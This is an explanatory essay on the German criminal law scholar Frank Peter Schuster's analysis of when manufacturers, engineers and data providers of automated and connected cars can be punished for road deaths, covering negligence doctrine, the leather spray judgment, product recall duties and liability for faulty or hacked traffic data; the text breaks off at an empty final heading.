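# Frank Peter Schuster on the criminal liability of manufacturers of automated vehicles

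## Schuster's question and the German law behind it

Frank Peter Schuster is a German professor of criminal law. In talks and papers since 2015, he has asked when a court may punish the people who build automated cars, including managers, engineers, programmers and suppliers of software and data, for deaths and injuries on the road. Any crime they have committed is nearly always one of negligence. German lawyers developed the rules of negligence mostly for people at the scene, such as a driver who looked away or a surgeon whose hand slipped. An engineer is not at the scene when the car hits a pedestrian. The decision that mattered may have been made years earlier, in a design meeting or a test report, and dozens of colleagues may have contributed to it.

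Schuster holds the chair for international criminal law, criminal procedure, and economic and tax criminal law at the Universität Würzburg. The law faculty's *Einladung* (2012) gives 6 July 2012 as the date of his inaugural lecture there. An earlier monograph, *Das Verhältnis von Strafnormen und Bezugsnormen aus anderen Rechtsgebieten*, is about how criminal provisions depend on rules from other fields of law. The same problem recurs throughout his work on cars, because much of what a careful manufacturer must do is set out in civil law and technical regulation, not in the German Criminal Code (StGB).

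Schuster came to automated driving through Würzburg's conferences on technology law. His December 2015 talk, *Providerhaftung und der Straßenverkehr der Zukunft* (Schuster, 2015), was about the companies that feed data to connected cars. The next conference, in Munich, had "emergency algorithms" as its theme. His talk there on 30 May 2016, *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller* (Schuster, 2016), was about cars that can no longer avoid a crash. Both talks became chapters under the same titles in a 2017 conference volume. The Munich chapter replies to the criminal lawyer Jan Joerden. Schuster opens it by saying that his task is to take the side of the new technology, so the chapter is partly advocacy, though candid.

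An article on crash algorithms followed in the journal RAW (2017, page 13), and then one on manufacturers, "Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit der Hersteller beim automatisierten Fahren", in the motoring-law journal DAR (2019, page 6). Schuster has also written the commentary on section 15 StGB in Schönke/Schröder, a standard work on the German Criminal Code, for several years together with Detlev Sternberg-Lieben. The 2025 edition is renamed *Tübinger Kommentar Strafgesetzbuch*, and Schuster is now the sole author of the part on sections 15 to 18.

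### The offences

German criminal law punishes only intentional conduct unless a provision expressly covers negligence (section 15 StGB). Three such provisions matter for harm on the road. Negligent homicide (section 222) carries up to five years in prison, negligent bodily injury (section 229) up to three, and negligent dangerous interference with road traffic (section 315b(5)) up to two. A court can impose a fine instead in each case.

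Section 315b is the least familiar of the three. It covers people who endanger someone's life or health, or another person's property of significant value, by damaging vehicles or installations, putting obstacles in the road or interfering in a similar and equally dangerous way, even if nobody is hurt. Negligent damage to property is otherwise not a crime in Germany, so section 315b covers cases that the other two provisions miss. The threshold for "significant value" is low. Schuster (2017), in *Providerhaftung und der Straßenverkehr der Zukunft*, follows the prevailing opinion and sets it at 750 euros. Of the 179,002 defendants the courts dealt with for road traffic offences in 2014, only 1,067 fell under section 315b, counting both intentional and negligent cases. Schuster expects connected driving to give the provision an importance nobody had foreseen.

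Intentional offences play a minor role, because a manufacturer wants to sell cars and has no wish to hurt anyone. The exceptions are a company that knowingly keeps selling a dangerous car and, more disputed, a programmer who decides in advance whom a car will hit.

### How negligence works

Suppose a driver on a town street overtakes a cyclist at a distance of half a metre, and the cyclist falls under the car and dies. A German court works through several steps to convict the driver under section 222.

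The analysis begins with causation, which rules out few people. The death would not have happened without the overtaking, but it also would not have happened if nobody had sold the driver the car or if the engineer had not designed it. Later steps distinguish the driver from the seller and the engineer.

The core is the duty of care, which requires a person to do what a careful person in the same role would have done, judged by what could be known at the time. For this driver, a written rule mostly defines the duty. The German road traffic regulations require a car to leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist in town. Such rules are a guide, but the duty can require more. For example, a careful driver leaves even more room for a cyclist who is wobbling.

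The next requirement is foreseeability. The driver must have been able to expect the harm in its main outline, and that requirement is easily met here. The driver need not have foreseen that the handlebar would catch the wing mirror in just this way. Foreseeability is judged as of the moment of acting, but a judge who already knows about the death may find it more predictable than it was. *Strafrechtliche Produktverantwortung für Softwarefehler bei autonomen Systemen* (2019), an unsigned information letter on the Würzburg law faculty's website, applies the same caution to software, where programming errors are almost unavoidable and hindsight is therefore especially unfair to the programmer.

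The breach must also be linked to the death. In 1957 the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a lorry driver who had passed a cyclist at about 75 centimetres. The cyclist was very drunk and might well have swerved under the wheels even if the driver had kept the proper distance. The court held that the death could not be attributed to the driver, because any doubt about whether keeping that distance would have prevented it works in the defendant's favour. The criminal lawyer Claus Roxin has long argued for a stricter view, under which it is enough that the careless conduct clearly raised the risk. The dispute matters to engineers because a prosecutor may be able to show that a company skipped a test but not that the test would have caught the fault.

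Last, the court asks whether this particular driver, given their abilities, could have taken the required care and foreseen the danger. A driver who has a first seizure at the wheel, without warning, could not have done so and is not punished.

### Permitted risk, attribution and trust

A driver who does everything right may still hit the cyclist. The car might pass at walking pace with two metres to spare, only for the bicycle's front wheel to drop into a pothole and the cyclist to fall under the car. The driver knew that driving near cyclists always endangers them a little, but has committed no crime. This is a permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), a danger the law allows people to create, and harm arising from it goes unpunished if they took the required care. Road traffic is the classic case. Nobody proposes to ban cars, even though Germany had 3,459 road deaths in 2015, nearly six times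 its 589 victims of murder and manslaughter.

The same reasoning applies to products. According to the information letter, selling a risky technical product is not negligent if its benefits are so great that society tolerates the possible harm, and a product that reduces dangers people already accept does not have to be perfectly safe from the first day. The limit of tolerated risk is hard to determine, because a team that trains a pedestrian detector has often had no figure for how many misses are too many, unlike the overtaking driver, who has a figure in metres. The team must ask what a careful manufacturer would have done after weighing the risks to users against the cost of more safety. *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge und strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* (Özcan, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Kiel, covers criminal product liability together with what its subtitle calls the "unregulated" permitted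 risk.

Under the test of objective attribution (*objektive Zurechnung*), a result is legally a person's doing if they created a disapproved danger and that danger led to the result. The careful driver does not meet the first condition, because the danger was permitted. The driver who left half a metre meets the first condition but not always the second. If the cyclist only breaks a wrist but then dies when the ambulance crashes on the way to hospital, the driver is responsible for the broken wrist but not for the death. The close pass created a disapproved danger of falling under a car, whereas the cyclist died from the ordinary danger of being on the road.

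The two ideas overlap, and German lawyers do not always classify permitted risk the same way. In the information letter, it marks the limit of the duty of care. Schuster treats it as a matter of attribution when he writes that nobody is responsible for unavoidable "outliers" in mass traffic, because nobody created an impermissible risk. Either way, the defendant is not criminally liable. But the classification can matter in a harder case, and Schuster ended his Munich talk by asking whether permitted risk might rule out attribution even for a crash algorithm.

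Under the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), people may normally rely on others to act carefully. For example, a driver overtaking a cyclist may assume that the cyclist will not turn left without looking or signalling. The driver may not rely on this if there are signs to the contrary, such as when the cyclist is a small child or plainly drunk. Without the principle, traffic would stop, because everyone would have to drive as if everyone else were about to make a mistake.

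Schuster extends this principle of trust from road traffic to the division of labour. He writes that data providers may in principle trust the work of carefully chosen staff and suppliers, but must still check and monitor regularly. A court must also positively establish the defendant's own breach and state which measures would have prevented the harm. These requirements protect people from blame for the mistakes of others, but in a long supply chain they also let each person point to a colleague or supplier whom they had good reason to trust. The prosecutor can then often allege only a fault in selection or supervision.

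### Why not the keeper, the user or the car?

With these tools Schuster (2017), in *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller*, goes through the possible defendants and strikes most of them out.

He begins with the keeper (*Halter*), the person who runs the car on their own account and is usually its owner. Under section 7 of the StVG, the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable for death, injury and damage from the car's operation even without fault, and compulsory insurance covers this liability. Schuster wants to retain this rule for automated cars, even for accidents that nobody could have avoided, because the car is a source of danger, the keeper gets most of the benefit from it, and the keeper can and must insure the risk. Claims against the manufacturer would then arise mainly when insurers try to recover what they have paid. Criminal law has no equivalent liability because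 it follows the principle *nulla poena sine culpa*, no punishment without guilt, and a keeper whose car kills someone through a hidden software fault has done nothing wrong. A keeper who neglects the brakes can be charged, but the charge rests on carelessness rather than on keeping the car.

Schuster argues that the person in the driving seat can be responsible only to the extent that he or she can control the system. In fully automated operation, that person will therefore usually not be liable. Merely switching the car on is not negligent either, once the authorities have approved it for the road.

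How far this holds depends on the kind of car, and the statute has changed since he wrote. The 2017 amendment to the StVG lets drivers hand over control to a highly or fully automated system and turn their attention from the traffic, provided they stay alert enough to take back control when the system prompts them or when circumstances plainly require it. The 2021 amendment allows cars without a driver in approved operating areas, under a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres from outside it. So a driver who sleeps through a takeover prompt in a car of the 2017 type is still a plausible defendant, even though the statute calls the function "fully automated". Schuster's argument fits the passengers of a driverless car much better, but the technical supervisor is then a possible defendant who is not on his list.

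The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. Schuster recalls that people once put animals on trial. Bern held proceedings against cockchafer grubs in 1478 and 1479, which ended with a ban by the Bishop of Lausanne, and the people of Ansbach hanged a wolf in 1685. A modern version could attach a fund to each car for paying fines, or have a car that malfunctions badly destroyed or reprogrammed. Following Sabine Gleß and Thomas Weigend, who discussed the idea in 2014, Schuster rejects it as punishment because a computer cannot form a will of its own or feel a sanction as an evil. In the slides for his talk, he also ruled the idea out for future law.

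### Is compensation enough?

Schuster sees no gaps in German civil liability, but he thinks it is not enough without criminal law, even if the keeper's insurer pays every victim. Money rarely undoes a physical or psychological injury. If the victim dies at once, there is hardly any claim for pain and suffering for the heirs to inherit. He also argues that civil law does not aim to punish, and that prevention is at most a welcome side effect.

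These reasons are not equally strong. Since July 2017 close relatives have had their own claim for grief under the Civil Code, which somewhat weakens the point about sudden death. The claim about prevention is more doubtful. Many economists who study tort law regard deterrence as its main purpose, and a manufacturer that faces insurers' claims over thousands of identical cars has good reason to fix a fault. The best answer, from the information letter, is that companies and insurers can price in damages beforehand, so the threat of paying loses much of its effect. A prison sentence for a manager is harder to price in. The point about blame still stands, because compensation settles who bears a loss but not whether anyone did wrong.

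### People, not companies

German criminal law punishes only individuals, so it cannot punish the company, which would be the obvious party to blame. But under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (OWiG), the authorities can fine a company when one of its managers has committed an offence connected with the business. Failing to supervise staff properly can be such an offence, so a low-ranking programmer's carelessness may lead to a fine if a superior was careless in supervising. In 2019 the maximum fine was five million euros if the manager's crime was negligent and ten million if it was intentional, though a fine could exceed these limits to take away the profit.

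When the information letter appeared in November 2019, the Justice Ministry was planning to replace these fines with sanctions of up to 5 or 10 percent of average annual turnover. The government adopted a bill in 2020, but it lapsed because parliament did not pass it before the 2021 election. Companies therefore remained subject to regulatory fines, and even these require an offence by a person. For a prison sentence or a criminal fine, prosecutors have to find a particular manager, designer or programmer who is personally to blame.

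## A defect that kills: design, testing, monitoring and recall

As Gless and Janal (2016) describe it, after a collision everyone looks first at the car that caused it and then at the driver, whose hands were never on the wheel. Attention then moves to the keeper, and increasingly to the manufacturer, the software company and its programmers. The people at these companies knew different things at different times, from the first design to the last chance of a recall.

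Suppose a model of automated car brakes reliably for people on foot, but at dusk its software often classifies a person in a wheelchair as street furniture. Two years after the model goes on sale, one of the cars kills a wheelchair user at a crossing. Whom a court can convict depends largely on who in the company knew or should have known of the defect, and when.

### Design and testing

Most of the manufacturer's duties come from civil product liability. Civil courts distinguish faults of design, production and instruction, and they also require manufacturers to monitor products after sale and recall them if necessary. Brian Valerius expects the same duties to apply to the makers of autonomous cars, in Hilgendorf's *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017), the conference volume that also contains Schuster's two chapters. A badly soldered camera in a single car would be a production fault,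 whereas the wheelchair problem is a design fault present in every car of the series.

A careful designer works to the state of science and technology, meaning the established knowledge in the field at the time of sale that makes it possible to notice and avoid a danger. This standard is stricter than industry custom. If researchers had already shown that detectors trained on walking pedestrians miss wheelchair users, a team that ignored the finding cannot defend itself by pointing out that its competitors ignored it too. Valerius sees a breach only if the programming was already out of date when the developers built it in. Later progress can create a duty to recall the car, but it does not make the original design careless.

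Münster's *Bestrafte Innovation?* (2022), a Hamburg doctoral thesis on criminal liability for selling autonomous machines, counts about 34,000 DIN technical standards in Germany alone. Complying with them is only an indication of care, partly because a standard records what experts already know and may be obsolete by the time it appears. Private bodies write these standards, and in a commentary passage that Münster quotes, Schuster and Sternberg-Lieben warn that if courts were bound by such rules, the legislature would be giving up its power to private parties without legitimacy. A company is also not automatically negligent if it departs from a standard.

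When Münster finished his research in October 2020, there was no settled state of science and technology for autonomous systems. If only a handful of companies can build a product, they more or less define the standard by which a court will later judge them. Wigger thinks the standard can cope with fast development because the duty to monitor products makes up for its gaps. Münster replies that monitoring comes too late to establish whether the first sale was careful, and he seems right. A court then has to ask what a careful person in the same role would have done, and it may demand more of a specialist who knows more than the average. Münster also cites Schuster's commentary for this position.

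This makes testing especially important. Ignorance does not excuse a company if it could have learned of the risk, and Münster infers from this a duty to generate new knowledge about risks through extensive training and test runs. The duty grows with the number of people who will encounter the machine without any instruction in how it works, a group that includes everyone on a public road. A manufacturer may have to develop its own testing methods if the existing ones are too crude. In the wheelchair case, a careful test team would at least have listed the kinds of people who use crossings and tested the detector on each kind in poor light.

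Who is criminally liable for the omission depends on how the company divided the work. A developer who left wheelchair users out of the training data could be prosecuted. If that developer reported the gap and a manager released the software anyway, the manager is the stronger candidate for prosecution. If the test plan didn't cover wheelchair users, prosecutors must find out whose job it was to write the plan. They cannot combine one employee's knowledge with another's carelessness, because a single person has to fulfil every element of the offence.

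### Instructions, approval and sale

A company that cannot remove a danger can sometimes warn people about it. It must then consider how people will really use the car, including foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who relies on a lane-keeping system to do all the driving. But a warning works only if the person who reads it can do something about the danger. A manual that describes the weakness at dusk may help a driver who still has to watch the road, but it does nothing for the person in the wheelchair, who has never seen it, and little for a passenger in a car without a steering wheel.

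If neither a better design nor a warning is enough, the company may have to keep the product off the market. Civil courts decide this by weighing the kind and likelihood of harm against the product's benefit. Some risk will remain because, as the Würzburg information letter points out, no manufacturer or authority can foresee every interaction between a product and the people around it.

Schuster gives considerable weight to the official approval a vehicle needs before it is sold. In his chapter on crash algorithms he writes that once a vehicle is approved for the road, its sale and operation fall within permitted risk, even though manufacturer and keeper can never rule out an accident with injuries. This is convincing for the ordinary residual risk. A court has no careless act to punish if the manufacturer tested properly, disclosed the results and received approval, and a fault that nobody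 could have found then kills someone.

Schuster's sentence does not cover a manufacturer that knows of a fault. The commentary, which Münster also cites on this point, allows manufacturers in principle to rely on an authority's finding that a product is harmless. Münster accepts the principle but denies that approval sets a final limit on the duty of care. The company often understands a new technology better than the officials who examine it, and an approval for one design may not fit a variant of it. The leading German judgment on the problem is not about cars.

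### Leather spray

From late 1980, a company in Mainz that made sprays for shoes and leather received reports that customers had developed coughing, shortness of breath, fever and, in some cases, fluid in the lungs after using them. The company changed the recipe and commissioned tests, but nobody could find the substance responsible. At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the managing directors heard the chief chemist and decided against a sales stop or a recall unless further tests showed a genuine product fault or a demonstrable risk to consumers. The sprays stayed on sale and more people fell ill.

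In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the managers' convictions (BGHSt 37, 106). The offence was negligent bodily injury for some of the earlier injuries. Injuries after the meeting counted as dangerous bodily injury, an intentional offence, because by then the managers knew what the spray might do and had accepted it.

The court treated selling more cans after the meeting as an act, and failing to recall cans already in the shops as an omission. German law punishes an omission only if the person had a special duty to prevent the harm (section 13 StGB). The court derived this duty from the earlier sale, since anyone who has created a danger must keep it from turning into harm. It did not require proof that the first sale had been careless. Münster reproduces the court's central reasoning that the law generally forbids creating dangers that go on to injure other people, and that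 the general protection of bodily integrity is a sufficient basis for this without a special statute.

The court also rejected the defence's argument that no single director could have brought about a recall because the others would have voted against it. Each director had to make every reasonable use of his rights of participation to obtain a decision to recall. Otherwise all of them could escape liability by pointing to one another. A director also could not limit his responsibility to his own department, because a crisis that affects the whole company is a matter for the whole management. For a car manufacturer, this means that the head of sales cannot treat reports about wheelchair users as a problem for the software department. A director who argues and votes for a recall but loses is in a much better position than one who stays silent because the result seems certain.

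Causation was another obstacle, because nobody identified the harmful substance. The court accepted that the spray had caused the injuries because the trial judges had properly excluded every other explanation. This reasoning may matter more for cars than for sprays. Engineers often cannot say why a neural network misclassified a particular image, but they can show from the car's records that the brakes worked, the camera was clean and the software gave no command to stop. Prosecutors would still have to show that a particular person's breach led to the death.

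The judgment does not fully settle how far civil duties carry over into criminal law, since the court said only that there was much to suggest that the same duties apply. According to the information letter, they coincide in principle but not completely. Civil law can demand more because it distributes losses that a company can insure, while criminal law, as the state's most severe instrument, should not reach slight mistakes. According to Münster, if the civil courts find no breach of duty, a criminal court should normally take that seriously, although it is not strictly bound by the finding. An engineer's duties under criminal law should therefore not normally go beyond those under civil law, and a civil judgment against the company does not settle whether an engineer is guilty.

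### Does approval protect a firm that knows?

The leather spray judgment is hard to reconcile with Schuster's view of approval. Many German criminal lawyers hold that earlier conduct creates a duty to act only if it was wrongful. If selling an approved car was a permitted risk, it was not wrongful, so the maker would seem to have no criminal duty to recall the car. A better approval would therefore weaken the duty, which is hard to accept.

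The information letter justifies the later duties as part of an exchange. The law tolerates some design faults, and in return those who profit from the sale must keep monitoring the product and act when they learn of new dangers. A second argument is that a manufacturer of connected cars keeps a good deal of control over them, because it can change their software or disable a function remotely. The company in Mainz had no such control over the spray cans it had sold. Control over a source of danger is a recognised basis for a duty to act, whether or not the sale was wrongful.

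Approval should not protect a firm that learns of a serious fault, because it is based on what the authority knew and the risk it accepted, and neither included the new fault. In the leather spray case, the court held that the managers had to act regardless of what the competent authorities thought necessary. Medicines law supports the same conclusion. Münster explains that a person who sells an approved medicine may normally assume that it is harmless and therefore lacks intent, but that this does not apply in the same way to the manufacturer, who is much closer to the product. Schuster's sentence is best read as a rule about unknown faults, because he mentions accidents that a manufacturer can never exclude, which differ from an accident that its own engineers have predicted in an email.

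A manager who knows of the defect may have committed an intentional offence rather than a negligent one. According to the information letter, this applies to failing to recall the car as well as to further sales. A manager acts with intent if they recognise that people may well be injured and accept this, even if they don't wish to hurt anyone. If somebody dies, intent to kill is harder to prove, because courts are slow to assume that a manager accepted a death. A manager who honestly trusted that all would go well is at most negligent.

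### From the first report to the recall

Product monitoring begins with complaints, workshop reports and accident data, and an automated fleet adds recordings of near misses. One report of a late stop for a wheelchair may be a coincidence. After the third, a careful manager would have the engineers reproduce the situation. The manager would also act to protect people before the cause was fully explained, and so avoid the mistake made in Mainz of waiting for proof.

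The company's response has to match the danger. A warning is the mildest measure, followed by a stop to further sales and then a recall. The sales stop is the easiest to justify because, according to the information letter, the company must repair new systems before delivering them. It is less clear whether it must also provide free repairs for cars already sold. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a care insurer's claim for the cost of refitting nursing beds that had a dangerous fault, because a warning had been enough to protect the patients. The case for a free repair is stronger when the fault endangers strangers on the road, because a warning to the owner does not reach them. If the fault is in the software, the repair may also cost very little per car. A public warning about a security gap can attract attackers, so the company may sometimes have to fix the gap first and explain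 afterwards.

Suppose the engineers confirm that the detector is weak at dusk but need months to retrain it. Under the German principles, the company would still have to act before a fix was ready. It would have to ask whether it could avoid the danger by keeping the cars away from certain roads or conditions, and if not, whether the remaining risk was small enough for them to go on driving. The obvious first step would be to stop the cars from driving themselves at dusk.

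Since 2021, section 1f(3) of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) has required manufacturers of driverless cars to carry out a risk assessment, show the authorities how they did it, and prove that they have secured the car's critical parts against the dangers they identified. They must also write a system description and an operating manual, offer training to the people who run the cars, and demonstrate that the radio connection is safe enough. Further duties concern attacks on the car's electronics, the only case in which the subsection requires manufacturers to notify the authorities immediately and take action. The general duty to recall a car with an ordinary design fault comes from European type-approval law and the principles of product liability, not from this subsection.

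Even so, section 1f may be important in a criminal case, mainly as a source of evidence. A risk assessment records which dangers the company considered and what it did about them. If the company rated the danger to wheelchair users at dusk as high but recorded no countermeasure, the prosecutor can use the assessment to trace the people responsible. If the assessment omits that danger, the question is whether a careful author would have thought of it.

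### The accident at Alzenau

In 2012 a car with a lane-keeping assistant drove into the town of Alzenau at high speed. According to the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, the driver had suffered a stroke shortly before and lost consciousness. The assistant kept the car in its lane, and the car struck and killed a young mother and her child. Without the assistant, it would probably have left the road before it reached the houses. The information letter says in a single line that the assistant led to the deaths. That is a fair description of causation, but it leaves out the stroke and does not show that anyone was careless.

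The case is difficult because the system did what its designers intended, which was to keep a car on the road when its driver was no longer steering properly. The designers could certainly have foreseen that drivers sometimes lose consciousness, and perhaps also that the system would then carry the car further than it would otherwise have gone. A conviction would therefore depend on whether they breached their duty of care. A prosecutor would have to show that in the years before 2012 a careful manufacturer would have made the system recognise an unconscious driver and stop the car, and that this was technically possible without creating worse dangers, such as sudden motorway stops caused by false alarms. Systems that stop the car when the driver no longer reacts became common only later.

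The benefit of the assistant also counts. Drivers who briefly drift out of their lane kill themselves and others, and a system that keeps them in it may prevent many more deaths than it causes. On these facts, permitted risk seems the better answer for the original design. After Alzenau, however, the danger was no longer theoretical, and a company that developed its next system without considering an unconscious driver would have a much weaker defence. That would not make every older car defective, because German product safety law, as Münster describes it, does not treat a product as dangerous merely because a safer one is possible.

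### What can anyone foresee in a system that learns?

Developers write only part of what determines a learning system's behaviour. The rest comes from training data, so the system can behave in ways that surprise them. A defendant might therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen that the car would mistake the victim for a bollard.

The defence is weaker than it sounds, because the law requires only that the harm was foreseeable in its main outline. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend (2016) compare the developer to a zoo director who lets a tiger out and then pleads that nobody can control a wild animal. People who release a machine they know they cannot fully predict can foresee that it may do harm. But that argument, taken alone, would make nearly every accident foreseeable and the sale of any learning car a potential crime. Gless and her co-authors therefore want to limit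 liability to people who fail to take reasonable measures against the risks.

Susanne Beck, whose chapter follows Schuster's in Hilgendorf's volume, starts from the theory of negligence. She argues that autonomous machines create a new kind of situation, so lawyers must adapt the requirements of negligence in general before applying them to the various people involved. Münster draws on an existing category, negligence in taking on a task (*Übernahmefahrlässigkeit*). A surgeon who attempts an operation beyond their skill may be negligent for having started it, even if they then do their best. A manufacturer might likewise be negligent for selling a system whose recognisable risks outweigh its benefits and which it cannot make any safer. Münster admits that the parallel is imperfect, because the surgeon lacks a skill that others have, while the manufacturer deliberately gives up control to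 make the system autonomous.

These approaches move the decision away from foreseeability and towards the duty of care, which seems right. In the wheelchair case, everyone could foresee that a detector might miss somebody, so it is more useful to ask whether reasonable testing would have shown that it missed wheelchair users far more often than others. If so, the complexity of the network does not excuse the developers. If the failure needed a mirrored van, a low sun and a particular type of wheelchair, it was probably within the permitted risk, at least until the first report. Updates complicate this timeline, because releasing software that changes how the car behaves is in effect a new product decision. The manager who approves the release should have to answer for what the company knows on that day, including what it has learned since the first sale.

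### Why few cases reach a verdict

German courts have long punished manufacturers for deadly products. In the 1950s they convicted several of negligent homicide after unsafe electrical plugs killed users. But such cases are rare. Münster cites a collection of criminal product liability cases from 1929 to 1992 with only 122 decisions, and most of the convictions he reviews ended in a fine. In October 2020 he wrote that a death or injury caused by a newly marketed autonomous system was still a theoretical case in Germany.

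One reason is that a conviction requires proof of an individual's breach and its link to the harm, whereas a civil claimant need only prove that a product fault caused the damage. Münster suspects that companies also avoid investigations by issuing warnings and recalls early, which would mean that the threat of punishment sometimes works without a trial. Prosecutors can also drop a case in return for a payment under section 153a of the Code of Criminal Procedure. The proceedings over the sleeping pill Contergan (thalidomide), which caused severe birth defects, ended after the manufacturer had agreed to pay the victims a large sum, and no court decided which of its managers had been to blame.

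## Wrong data and hacking in connected cars

A car can kill someone even if nothing in it is defective. An automated car's sensors can recognise objects 200 or 300 metres away, but not round a bend or over a hill. The industry therefore wants cars to exchange information with one another, with traffic lights and with a shared database, which Schuster calls a "traffic cloud". In his chapter on provider liability, he asks who is responsible if the database is wrong or hacked. He admits that much of his answer is speculation, because he expected connected driving to take decades to arrive.

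Suppose road workers close a lane behind a bend on a country road, and a map company records the closure a day late. In the meantime, approaching cars receive data showing that the lane is open. One of them takes the bend at 90 km/h and kills a worker.

### Whose information was it?

The operator of the database will point out that the mistake was the map firm's. When Schuster wrote, the Telemedia Act (TMG) gave many internet companies a defence of this kind. The Act limited liability under other laws, including criminal law, and created none of its own. A mobile network that only carried other people's data was largely exempt, and a company that stored customers' files was not responsible for them until it knew of something unlawful. A company was fully responsible for its own information. The legislature was not thinking of serious injuries when it set these limits, and most court cases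 were about insults, trademarks and copyright.

Schuster argues that everything in the traffic database counts as the operator's own information. This is obvious for data its employees collect, such as pictures taken by the driver of a camera car. But the operator will also buy finished maps and receive sensor data from cars on the road. According to Schuster, the operator adopts this material as its own by processing it and merging it into a single picture of the road, so that users can no longer tell who supplied what. German courts are reluctant to find adoption and have rejected it for rating portals, forum posts and auction platforms. But a forum reader can see that a stranger wrote the post, whereas the car receives only the operator's statement that the lane is free. Some lawyers reject the idea of adoption altogether, but Schuster expects them to reach the same result because the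 operator selects the data and controls its use.

His conclusion still holds, although the German Digital Services Act (DDG) replaced the TMG in 2024 and the limits on liability are now in the EU's Digital Services Act. The EU rules protect a company that stores information only if the information comes from its users and the company's role is neutral. A map bought from a supplier does not come from users, and an operator that turns sensor readings from customers' cars into a live map is hardly neutral, even though the readings do come from users.

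Schuster found the closest precedents in American cases about aviation charts. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court held the publisher Jeppesen liable for a defective chart of a landing approach, although the faulty procedure came from the US aviation authority. But that was civil liability without fault, which has no counterpart in German criminal law.

### The operator's own breach

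Once the operator loses the exemption, the ordinary rules of negligence apply, and each person is liable only for their own carelessness. If one of the operator's employees had overlooked the closure, that employee would be the obvious defendant. But here the map firm was late, and everyone at the operator may have done their work properly.

Schuster thinks a charge could be possible if the operator chose its suppliers or staff badly, or failed to check and supervise them. For example, a purchasing manager might have picked the map firm because it was cheap, knowing that its updates often arrived late, or the person responsible for data quality might never have compared the firm's files with the road authority's notices. But some checks would not have saved the worker even if someone had done them. A monthly spot check, for example, would probably not have caught a closure update that was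 one day late.

On civil liability, Schuster says that users may expect more safety the more lives depend on correct data, and he treats a breach of these civil safety duties as relevant to criminal negligence too. He does not say how often an operator must check the suppliers it trusts, but the same principle suggests that it should check lane closures much more closely than the opening hours of petrol stations. If three cars have braked hard at the same bend within an hour, the operator can no longer rely on a file that shows the lane as open. A connected system produces such warnings all the time, so its operator has less excuse for trusting suppliers blindly than most companies have.

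Even a well-run database will contain some errors, and Schuster counts these unavoidable "outliers" as permitted risk because of the system's benefits. He notes that about 40 percent of deaths on country roads happen in accidents on bends, where a warning from outside the car could help most. If the law permits such a database because it saves lives, the law cannot punish the database's managers for the few errors that remain despite good checks. But a company must not be able to excuse every error as an outlier. If closures that begin on a weekend regularly reach the database only on Monday, the fault is in how the company organised its work.

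The clerk at the map firm who failed to process the road closure could also be a defendant, provided the clerk could have known that cars would steer by the data. The clerk is more directly connected to the death than anyone at the operator.

The car's designers also have to explain why the car relied on the database. Schuster mentions drivers whose navigation devices led them into the Rhine at a ferry landing. No court ruled on these accidents, but he considers them different because a driver must not follow a device blindly. A driverless car has nobody on board to question the data. He thinks such cars may rely on outside data to some extent even for safety, and that companies which advertise connected driving as safer cannot claim after an accident that they never meant it that way. However, German traffic rules require drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see. A cautious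 designer would let the database slow the car down before a bend but never speed it up. Such caution would give up the space and fuel that lorries can save by driving in close convoy, because they must rely on one another's signals to do so.

### The same mistake in contract law

Contract law treats the late entry differently. Schuster imagines that the buyer of a connected car also signs a long-term support contract with the database operator. Under section 278 of the Civil Code, the operator is then responsible for the fault of anyone it uses to perform the contract, as if the fault were its own. Choosing the map firm carefully and checking its work does not excuse the operator. Schuster would even consider applying the rule to other drivers whose cars supply sensor data. The operator must also prove that it was not at fault, and the injured customer does not have to name the person who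 made the mistake.

Passengers may be able to rely on the buyer's contract, but the road worker's family cannot. They would depend mainly on the keeper's insurance, though they could also sue the operator for negligence. A negligence claim, like a criminal conviction, requires proof that the operator itself was careless. So a judgment ordering the operator to compensate a customer for the map firm's mistake is not evidence that anyone at the operator committed a crime.

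### The attacker

Even if the map firm entered the closure on time, an outsider could break into the database and mark the lane as free. When Schuster wrote, researchers had already disabled a car's brakes over Bluetooth, and the German motoring club ADAC had found a security gap that apparently let outsiders open the doors of two million cars by mobile phone signal. He imagines attackers sending convoys of lorries into small villages where the lorries cannot turn round.

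Schuster sees no need for new offences because existing ones cover the attacker. Intentional dangerous interference with road traffic carries up to five years in prison, or one to ten years if the attacker meant to cause an accident. If somebody dies, the charge may be manslaughter or murder. Breaking into the system can be a crime even before any car reacts, for example data espionage, data alteration or computer sabotage. The slides for Schuster's talk briefly indicate that German law also applies to an attacker abroad if the harm occurs in Germany. However, the police will seldom find the attacker.

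### Security duties as a standard of care

Prosecutors may therefore turn to the people who left the system open. Before 2015, companies that only stored or transmitted other people's data had no general duty to monitor it, so they had little reason to spend money on keeping attackers out. The IT Security Act of July 2015 amended the TMG to require all providers to protect their systems against unauthorised access and outside attacks, for instance with encryption and authentication, as far as this was technically possible and economically reasonable. A provider that failed to prevent unauthorised access risked a fine of up to 50,000 euros.

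Schuster suggests that criminal courts could use such duties as the standard of care for negligence. Hornung, who spoke at the same Würzburg conference, also asked how the new duties affect general standards of negligence. The idea is attractive because it gives courts a written rule to start from, although expert witnesses would have to assess what counts as "economically reasonable" security. Schuster also thinks the government might classify the traffic database as critical infrastructure. Its operator would then have to take any security measure whose cost was not out of proportion to the consequences of a failure, and prove at least every two years that it had done so.

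The duty from the TMG has since moved to section 19(4) of the TDDDG, the act on data protection in digital services. An expanded version of the act on the Federal Office for Information Security has applied since December 2025. It covers larger operators of intelligent transport systems and larger car manufacturers, and it personally obliges their managers to put security measures in place and supervise them. This may be the most important change for a criminal court, because the older rules addressed the company, which cannot be a defendant.

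Schuster thinks a manager who notices an intruder and does nothing, accepting that people may be hurt, could be committing an intentional offence by omission. Lawyers disagree about whether the manager would be a perpetrator or only an accessory. The administrative fine does not rule out criminal liability, since German law gives the criminal offence priority.

### Is the attack the operator's doing?

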